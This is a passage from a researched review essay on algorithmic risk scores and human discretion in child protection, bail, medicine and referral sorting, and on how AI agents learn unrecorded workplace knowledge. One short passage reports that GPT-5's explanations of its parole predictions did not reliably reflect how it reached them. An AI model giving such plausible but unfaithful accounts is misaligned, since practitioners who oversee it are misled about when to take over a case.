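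These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who mainly compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using the tool with workers who had no tool. Together, the two studies suggest that workers using the tool produced smaller racial gaps than either the workers or the tool would have alone.

These findings warrant caution. The screening results come from comparing the periods before and after the launch, and the overall gap widened again in later years, though the improvement at the highest scores lasted. The researchers identified mistakes using foster care placement, the same outcome the tool was built to predict. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

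Critics also dispute whether a narrower gap is an improvement. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR 2019), an advocacy group, objected to claiming success by "ensnaring more white children in the system". The evidence is mixed on whether the gap narrowed that way. In the figures from Cheng and colleagues, screen-in rates rose for both Black and white children, but more for white children. In the simplest comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the rate for white children hardly changed and the rate for Black children fell by about four points. The studies count cases differently, one by child and the other by report, which may explain part of the disagreement.

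The county has answered its critics partly by commissioning an outside evaluation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the methods as strong but less robust than a randomised trial. The evaluation found that decisions to screen children in became more accurate, but decisions to screen them out may have become slightly less so. The county has also argued that because the tool is accurate, not using it might be unethical. That argument is weaker because the tool's accuracy is in predicting removals and new reports.

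Oregon's human services department stopped using a screening algorithm in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. In Allegheny, disparities narrowed after the introduction of a tool trained on records from an unequal system. This does not show that Oregon's tool was harmless, but it is a reason to measure a tool's effect before deciding whether to keep it.

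### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The February 2026 version covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, heard each allegation read out and decided together whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. Using the score was optional, but teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

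The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components fell, though none of the declines was significant at the 5% level. The trial found no clear change in removals or new reports, but it was too small to rule one out.

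Workers achieved this without investigating more families or following the score. They were about as likely to screen in children with high scores as children with low ones, whether or not they could see the score. This may be reasonable, because the new allegation is often decisive and the model did not use it. In the past year, the agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores, and another visit might have added little.

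Teams chose different children when they had the tool. Investigators, who were not told the scores, found injuries in about 11% of screened-in children when the team had access to the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. Screened-out children also had less harm later when the team had access. Among those with a score of 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it, although that difference also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.070).

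Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm did better together than either would have alone. The comparison with workers alone comes from the trial, but the law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test the algorithm alone, so they estimated its results. Under assumptions favourable to the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

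### Did the score free workers' attention?

The researchers' explanation is that the score summarised the family's history, so the team could focus on what the score left out. A worker who no longer has to piece together nine old reports can ask who has custody now, or whether this allegation differs from the last one.

The team's notes give some support for this. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Unlike many workers in Allegheny, these workers knew what the score was based on, and at the end of the trial supervisors could still explain that it only summarised history.

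But the change in discussion was small. A program that guessed from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to think about family history. A future trial could test this by giving some teams a one-page summary of that history with no score.

A second randomised trial had different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a risk score along with the usual records made more foster care placements and provided more services for the children at highest predicted risk. Little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found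 no evidence that racial disparities grew.

Northampton's supervisors seem to have taken a high score as a reason to act, since freeing their attention would not by itself explain why action rose at the top of the scale. The attention explanation may still be right for Colorado, where teams had a fresh allegation in front of them and were choosing which families to visit with a limited number of visits. Northampton's supervisors were deciding how closely to examine a case and what to do about it, and long-term risk may be more relevant to those decisions. The fall in later reports needs careful interpretation, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

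A third county fits neither pattern. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, only workers in morning meetings could see the score. Seeing the score led workers to screen in fewer low-risk reports, though this effect faded over time, and it had no effect on higher-risk reports. Workers' use of a score therefore seems to depend heavily on the decision and the office, and one successful trial is not enough to predict what will happen elsewhere.

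### How much discretion workers should have

People kept the final decision in all of these counties. The trials are therefore good evidence that a score can help workers who are free to disregard it, but they cannot show how much of the benefit came from that freedom. The strongest argument for letting workers overrule the score comes from cases like those Kawakami and colleagues describe, where a worker has just heard a decisive fact that the model cannot use.

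Allegheny's rule for high scores is the strongest argument for limiting workers' discretion to overrule the system. In the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, workers still screened out about a third of the reports that displayed the mandatory notice, so the rule left room for judgment. Yet racial gaps shrank most where it applied. Requiring a reason and a second opinion may be enough to discourage careless overrides without preventing well-founded ones. No trial has tested this by randomly assigning some teams a score alone and others a score with such a rule.

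Agencies could also learn which overrides to trust. Allegheny already requires supervisors to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory notice. If the county compared those reasons with later hospital records, it could see whether children do well when workers dismiss a report as retaliation between parents. Hospital records would not capture the distress an unnecessary investigation causes a family, and none of these studies measured it.

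It is also unclear whether newer staff can correct the tool as well as the workers who caught the faulty scores. By 2021, four of the nine call screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

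## Deciding which cases go to a person

In the child protection offices, people decided every case, with or without a score. A system could instead settle some cases itself and leave the rest to staff. This would save time, and would improve decisions if each case went to whichever is less likely to get it wrong. A large body of research suggests that practitioners are the better judge less often than they believe.

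### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1943 a researcher compared how well college counsellors and a formula predicted first-year students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but men's grades less well.

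Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing professionals' predictions with a formula's, and that the formula did at least as well in every one. By 1996 there were 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, about as good in 64, and clearly worse in eight, where "clearly" meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. The professionals' experience and training made little difference.

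In most of these studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used and more. They were also free to use their tacit knowledge, which weakens the case that such knowledge improves predictions.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. They did badly, partly because they were inconsistent. The researcher, Goldberg, built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test results. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied the same weights every time.

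*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that the formula beats the expert almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Suppose ten parole applicants have identical records and three of them reoffend. A common measure, the Brier score, penalises each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant reoffends and 0 if not. Predicting the same probability *p* for all ten gives an average penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which reaches its minimum of 0.21 at *p* = 0.3, the group's actual rate. An expert who predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, has an expected penalty of 0.25.

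The proof assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data. An expert who somehow knew which three would reoffend could score a perfect 0. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician could notice such things. He wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they said a case was different, and to ignore them if they still did worse than the formula. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. In the 136 studies, either real exceptions were rare or the clinicians treated too many cases as exceptions.

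The studies cover only questions with a few possible answers, and Meehl never proposed to do without clinicians. Recht adds that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of all cases and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

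A judge who releases more people will see more missed court dates and new arrests, even if she predicts them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm when both released the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so they could extrapolate from judges who had released nearly everyone with similar risk scores.

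Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were much less likely than the weaker ones to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, but their accuracy did not detectably improve.

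These findings are strong evidence against a general right to override, but a weaker test of tacit knowledge. The judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. A child protection screener who has just questioned a caller has more information that isn't in the file.

Giving discretion only to the best 10% of judges would also be hard, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

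### When to trust intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, studied the skill of experts. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the work is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable.

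A ward nurse often meets both conditions, because illness tends to show early signs and she may see within hours whether a patient got worse. But if a doctor acts on her warning and the patient recovers, she may not learn whether the patient had sepsis. Kahneman and Klein also think expertise is usually uneven, so a nurse who is excellent at spotting infection may be poor at predicting who will be readmitted next month.

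Some signs of immediate danger are fairly reliable, but the hotline worker may hear nothing more about a family she screens out unless someone reports it again. She has therefore had little chance to correct her sense of when a caller is lying. Other knowledge doesn't depend on trained intuition, as when one Allegheny screener knew that a child's father was in jail.

A bail judge is in the worst position of the three. Missed court dates and new arrests are hard to predict and may come months later, and a judge never finds out what the people she detained would have done. The feedback she does get is likely to be a shocking case. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau included court judges in a list of professions with poor expert performance. He put nurses and physicians on both that list and a list of professions with good expert performance, depending on the task.

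Kahneman and Klein think algorithms do better than people in two situations. When cues are weak, an algorithm can find them and use them consistently. When cues are so strong that the task is nearly automatic, people make mistakes because their attention lapses. Skilled practitioners are most useful between these extremes, and when a case is unlike anything in the data.

### The rule for handing over a case

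Computer scientists call the formal version of this problem learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model with two parts, a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the person should handle each case. Training requires past cases with the recorded data, the true outcome and the person's decision.

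For a case with recorded data *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the model is wrong and *h*(*x*) the chance that the person is wrong. If an error costs *k* and the person's time costs *c*, the system should hand the case over when

*k* · *h*(*x*) + *c* < *k* · *m*(*x*)

Older methods passed a case to a person whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. This rule also accounts for the person's skill, so a low-confidence case may stay with the model if the person would do no better.

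Suppose a clinic has to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. A mistake of either kind costs £200 on average, and a nurse's time costs £10 a letter.

| Kind of letter | Number per 100 | Model's error rate | Nurse's error rate | Cost per letter, model | Cost per letter, nurse | Who should sort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear complaint | 70 | 2% | 3% | £4 | £16 | Model |
| Several illnesses | 20 | 15% | 6% | £30 | £22 | Nurse |
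| Badly scanned | 10 | 12% | 8% | £24 | £26 | Model |

The nurse is better than the model at sorting badly scanned letters, but not by enough to justify the cost of her time. Sorting 100 letters by this rule costs £960, compared with £1,120 for the model alone and £1,820 for the nurse alone.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to a person, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases the person finds difficult. A hospital that has bought a finished model cannot do this, but *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows how to add a rejector to a fixed model.

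### Where the rule fails

Most clinics could not measure error rates as exactly as the table gives them. If the nurse has sorted 50 letters about several illnesses and got three wrong, her measured error rate is 6%, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%. The clinic should send her these letters only if her true rate is below 10%. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) both propose methods that need fewer recorded decisions. The second also covers several experts who can each take a limited number of cases, which matters when half of a morning's letters are complicated.

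A wrong label does more damage, because the model's and the person's error rates are both measured against it. Suppose a letter is labeled urgent in the clinic's records only if a specialist saw the patient within a week. Whenever the nurse correctly marks a letter urgent but the patient waits a month, her decision is counted as an error. The rejector then underestimates her accuracy and sends her fewer letters. In Allegheny County, a rejector trained on children's removals from home would likewise have measured screeners' errors against an outcome they were not trying to predict.

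The third failure is another broken-leg case. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a person who has information the model lacks, but the rejector has to assign cases without that information, using only the person's average error rate on cases that look the same to the system. Suppose the model gets two of every 100 clear letters wrong because those patients have since phoned the clinic to say they are worse. The nurse took the calls, so she would sort both letters correctly. Sending her all 100 would cost £1,000 of her time and prevent £400 of mistakes, and she would also get three other letters wrong. The rule therefore leaves all 100 with the model, and the two patients who phoned are left waiting.

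It would be better to let the nurse claim cases as well as receive them. If she can pull out those two letters, she prevents £400 of mistakes for £20 of her time, plus the time she spends finding them in the list. The bail study suggests that some people would claim far too many cases, so the clinic should check their reasons against what happened later, as Allegheny could do with its overrides. It may find that "the patient phoned" is a much better reason than "something about this letter".

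### People and AI together

Putting a person and an AI system on the same case does not reliably combine their strengths. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising in creating content and in tasks where people outperformed the AI system on its own.

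One explanation, suggested by the bail judges, is that a person who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its results, but only by picking out the cases it gets wrong. Picking the wrong cases makes the results worse. Missing information can also be the problem. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that AI predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information.

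The experiments predate current models, and their results may understate what people can do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that studies of this kind make it hard for participants to learn how to work with the system. A nurse who uses the same tool for a year and hears how her patients did may learn where it goes wrong.

Newer research on medical diagnosis is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that clinicians and AI models made from over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than clinicians alone or AI alone because the two made different kinds of error. In a simplified case where three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the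 time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. A second AI model that makes the same errors as the first may therefore add less than a weaker clinician who makes different ones.

Pooling answers takes more of people's time than deferral, though, because they have to work on every case. Written cases also leave out what a doctor would notice at the bedside, so the study may understate what clinicians can add.

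Language models are also reducing the advantage that people get from unstructured information. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, had seven models read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and predict who would be arrested again. Without special training for the task, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, outperformed a conventional model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 variables. A conventional model cannot use a remark about a broken leg unless someone has made a column for it. A language model can read the remark in the transcript, though it still has no access to information that nobody said or wrote down.

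GPT-5's explanations did not reliably account for its predictions. A practitioner who reads a convincing but false explanation may therefore leave a case with the system when she should have handled it herself.

### Losing the skill to take over

A practitioner who hands most cases to a system gets less practice and less feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition may no longer be met. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the video during the procedure.

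*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a large fall, but a change of season or a different mix of patients between the two periods could explain some of it.

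To test the effect more directly, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
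|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

This does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a temporary loss of skill could have faded. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. The trial was also small, and its margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

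Beginners may even learn from the system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, but the study included only six doctors.

In all these studies the doctor still did the whole examination. Deferral takes some cases away from the clinician entirely, so it could plausibly cause a greater loss of skill, though colonoscopy studies can't show that. The referral clinic could guard against this loss by sending the nurse one in 20 of the clear letters without showing her the model's answer. For every 1,000 letters, this would add about £420 to a total cost of £9,600. Reading these letters would keep her in practice and provide the up-to-date record of her errors that the hand-over rule needs.

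### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, emergency patient triage and many medical devices.

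Under the original text, these duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation should check the current text for the date that applies to its kind of system.

The Act does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a clinic could let a model sort most of its letters if staff can step in. It also does not require proof that the overseer's decisions are better than the system's. The bail judges also had the authority to override, and most used it badly.

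## How an AI agent can learn local practice

Suppose the referral clinic goes further and gives its letters to an AI agent, which reads each one, books an appointment and writes back to the family doctor. The agent would need to know that faxes from one surgery often arrive without their second page, and that a patient who has phoned to say she is worse should move up the list. The nurse knows both, but they aren't in any document. The agent could try to learn them by reading the clinic's documents, studying past letters, interviewing the nurse, taking her corrections, or using a skill file somebody has prepared.

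### Reading documents

An agent can search a clinic's policies, manuals and emails in minutes and will find things that staff have forgotten. Reading would have supplied much of the knowledge that Watson for Oncology lacked, such as knowledge of drug approvals and insurance rules. But an agent can't learn unrecorded knowledge by reading, and it may have no way to tell that anything is missing.

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent programming tasks from specialised projects and let it read every file. It solved 19.1% of the tasks. When they also gave it the code of every component that the correct solution relied on, its score rose by only about a fifth. They then had it explore each project and summarise the conventions it found, which improved the score by less than 5%.

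In one task, the agent had to set up a program that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test. The project puts each user's question into a standard template before searching, so the stored documents need the same template, but the agent left it out. It also failed to register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program look for one. Nothing in the project stated either rule. The agent never searched for them, and its reasoning contained no hint that it might be missing something.

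The developers could presumably have explained both rules in a minute. An error message would prompt a newcomer to ask someone, but this agent got none. A better search tool would not have helped, because the agent had no reason to use it.

### Studying past work

Records of finished work can contain knowledge that nobody has stated. Jiang and colleagues had their agent practise on such records before starting the real tasks. The agent took a piece of the project's code, deleted its contents and tried to rewrite it from a description. It then ran both versions on the same inputs. If the results differed, it revised its own version up to three times, and if it still failed, it could see the original. It then wrote down the rule that explained the difference, along with the evidence and a confidence score. PRAXIS attaches each rule to the relevant part of the code, so it appears automatically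 whenever the agent opens that part.

With this practice, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the best competing agent. The percentages fit a set of 131 tasks, which would mean the agent solved 17 more tasks than before practice but only six more than the competitor. When the agent extracted rules by reading the code instead of practising, it also solved 27.5%. The gain from practice depended heavily on the language model. The score rose from 16% to 43% with GPT-5.5, but only from 26% to 27% with Qwen3.6-Plus.

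Software suits this method because the agent can check its attempt against a working original within seconds. The clinic's agent could do something similar by sorting last year's letters and comparing its decisions with the nurse's. But the file contains her decisions without the phone calls that led to them. If she moved three letters up the list because the patients had rung, the agent might wrongly attribute the change to something the letters had in common.

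Records also show which documents staff use. *SkillForge* (2026), a system for technical support at a cloud computing company, collects the articles that staff linked to in past tickets. This is a simple way to separate the few useful pages of a manual from the rest.

Some evidence suggests that a model can pass on skills learned from past work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) suggests that an AI assistant for customer support spread the habits of skilled workers to novices. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). An earlier research team had interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide to responding to a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to write its own guide from 320 tutoring conversations,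 each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. They then gave different guides to 456 people who had never tutored maths and compared their replies with the experts'.

| Guide given to the novices | How far their replies scored below the experts' (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without any conversations | 0.48 |
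| GPT-4o's steps, from 320 conversations | −0.09 |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 0.46 |

The fourth group did about as well as the experts, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that experts know more than they can tell. The last row casts doubt on this, because when GPT-4o also had to fit its guide into three steps, novices did no better with it than with the guide from the interviews. The format of the experts' guide may therefore have limited it more than the experts' inability to explain themselves did. Their guide listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies, while GPT-4o's best guide made encouragement a separate step.

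GPT-4o itself rated the replies for usefulness and caring, and its guide clearly beat the interview guide on caring but not on usefulness. In a related test, GPT-4o's own replies scored higher than the experts', but nobody measured whether children learned more from them.

### Interviewing staff

An agent that interviews staff can ask why they do things a certain way, which their past work rarely explains. It can also talk to far more people than a human interviewer using cognitive task analysis, and can do so at any hour.

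*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent in simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees. The agent had to describe a data table with 5 or 20 columns. At first one employee knew what every column meant, and pieces of this knowledge then spread among colleagues much as an infection would. The agent started with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy, rewrote its description after each answer, looked for gaps, and followed up when an employee named a colleague who might know more. In 820 of 864 runs (94.9%), it achieved what the researchers call full recall, often without reaching the person who knew everything.

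This was an easy test because a language model played the employees, and each one had its share of the facts in writing. A real employee has to remember what a column means, realise that the agent needs that information, and put it into words. The recall measure was also lenient. A run counted as full recall if the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names before it asked anyone. The descriptions averaged only 2.65 out of 5 for how well they corresponded to the originals. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and mention early signs of better documentation.

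*InterviewPlayground* (2026) simulates harder interviews, in which the interviewees can have poor memories, disclose little or misunderstand questions. Interviewees with low understanding who are asked how an event changed them describe how their circumstances changed instead. An AI interviewer that does well with such people is more likely to do well with a tired nurse, but she may also have reasons for staying silent that no simulation includes.

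Trials with real people are more informative. In *SparkMe* (2026), 70 experts from seven professions each spent up to 45 minutes with an AI interviewer. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) reports interviews with 246 people, 45 of whom considered themselves experts. The AI interviewer estimated how much each person knew and adjusted its questions. Its estimate matched the person's own rating for 54 of the 73 who claimed basic knowledge and 58 of the 76 who claimed advanced knowledge. These trials show that professionals will complete an interview with an AI system. But both interviewers asked how people use AI tools at work, which is much easier to describe than how a nurse recognises an infection.

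A good conversation may also tell the agent little about how someone makes decisions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports on 46 adults who completed a one-hour interview with an AI system and then answered 25 questions about moral and personal dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that pointed towards the person's actual choice. Follow-up questions tailored to each person worked no better than fixed ones.

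These dilemmas had no right answers, and the interviews covered people's lives in general, so professional decisions may be easier to predict. The result still suggests that an agent should ask about particular decisions. The clinic's agent could show the nurse ten letters it had sorted differently from her and ask about each one. The letters would give her something concrete to react to, as a past emergency does in the critical decision method.

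Sometimes an expert has to help over a longer period. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer developed with the founder of a method for interviewing people about their inner experience. The developers turned the founder's judgment of good interviewing into criteria that others could inspect and score. They also replayed past interviews and compared the AI interviewer's next move with the human interviewer's. The work took five phases, which is realistic for one valuable skill but not for every task in a clinic.

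### Being corrected

Practitioners think to mention some things only when they see the work done wrong. A nurse might not think to say in an interview that faxed letters can arrive with pages missing, but she will mention it when the agent books an appointment from half a letter. She can also explain the correction in context, because the letter and the mistake are both in front of her.

The agent then has to decide how far the correction applies. If the nurse moves Mrs Khan's appointment from Friday to Monday, her reason could apply to all Friday appointments, to that consultant or only to Mrs Khan. Asking her for the reason takes a few seconds and is more reliable than guessing, but she may not have time to answer. She may also fix the booking herself without saying anything, and an agent that takes her silence for approval will make the same mistake again. *Feedback by Design* (2026) uses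 interviews with eleven experienced users of AI assistants to identify barriers to giving useful feedback.

Repeated correction also takes up experts' time. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes senior engineers supplying the same missing context over and over. Each failed attempt uses up some of the limited text a language model can work with at once, so a long series of corrections can make the agent's work worse.

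An agent can also learn from results, without anyone correcting it. PRAXIS gives each rule a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the agent uses a rule and the task fails, the score is multiplied by 0.8. If the rule contributes to a success, the gap between its score and 1 shrinks by a fifth. A rule at 0.90 would rise to 0.92 after one success, or fall to 0.72 after one failure and 0.58 after two. PRAXIS stops showing the agent any rule that falls below 0.70. This removes some bad rules quickly, but two failures with unrelated causes could remove a good one. A harmful rule could also survive for years if the harm shows up somewhere else, for example if a patient waits too long and nobody connects the delay with the agent's sorting.

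### Using skill files

A skill file gives the agent knowledge from any of these sources, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), 77% of the skill files it examined recommend good practices, 72% point to other references, half explain how to recover from failures and 45% list what the agent must not do. Experts can write such rules precisely, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that handwritten files are slow to extend and maintain.

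Good skill files clearly help. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on varied tasks with no skills, with skills selected and checked by people, and with skills the agents wrote themselves. The checked skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found that on a set of financial tasks, checked skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, but self-written ones raised it only to 0.371.

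Self-written skills may do poorly because the agent writes them from what it already knows. The models in *PRAXIS* and the tutoring study also wrote their own rules, but they learned them from a project's code or from experts' replies. The results on financial tasks also call for caution, because much of the benefit may have come from ready-made code rather than from anyone's judgment. Checked skills helped most in building investment portfolios (a gain of 0.278), where they contained code for the calculations, and far less in analysing companies (0.054).

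Adding more text to a skill can make results worse. *SoK* (2026) reports that focused skills of moderate length improved results by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones made them 2.9 points worse. A skill that works well elsewhere can also conflict with local practice. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a test in software projects where skills helped little and sometimes did harm because they conflicted with the project. Published advice from famous experts may also add little. *mimeo* (2026) compiled files from the public writing of four well-known AI researchers and tested them on ordinary engineering tasks. It found no difference in the quality of the agents' advice that remained significant after statistical correction.

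Yahoo has used skill files across the company, with a collection of 87 skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and the survey did not measure whether the agents' work improved.

### How much an agent can learn

Optimists expect more data and more interaction to capture most of what practitioners know. They think a model can learn from what experts do, so it hardly matters that experts cannot explain it. The tutoring study gives this view some support, and so does the PRAXIS agent's score, which rose steadily as the agent practised on more pieces of code.

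*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University on the company's own product, makes the broadest claim. The product turns work records and interviews into structured rules for agents. On 177 questions based on the work of 20 practitioners, an agent scored 70.6 out of 100 without these materials, 79.8 when it could search the raw records and 89.6 with the structured rules. The scores so far come from the company that sells the product, but if independent tests confirmed them, organising practitioners' experience would help about as much as having the records at all.

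The sceptical view follows Collins. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, proposes a system through which employees' AI assistants share what they have learned, but expects it to reach only relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but happen not to. An assistant's memory contains the traces people leave when they work with it. Sundaresan considers bodily skill and knowledge that belongs to a group "inherently beyond its reach".

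An AI agent does not always need a practitioner's bodily skill to use what the practitioner learns through it. For example, an agent that books appointments does not need to tell a hollow chest from a dull one by touch, as long as the doctor records what she felt.

The main dispute is about collective knowledge. A model that has read thousands of replies to children's mistakes has evidently learned something about how adults encourage a child, which is clearly a social norm. But it has learned the norm as it stood when people wrote those replies. Child protection workers gradually change their view of what counts as neglect by discussing cases with one another, and an agent trained on last year's decisions will keep applying last year's standard. Researchers could test the sceptics' claim in an office that has recently changed its standards, by comparing an agent that reads the new decisions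 with a new employee who also attends the meetings. If the agent kept up, there would be much less reason to treat collective knowledge as special.

### How an agent learns bad habits

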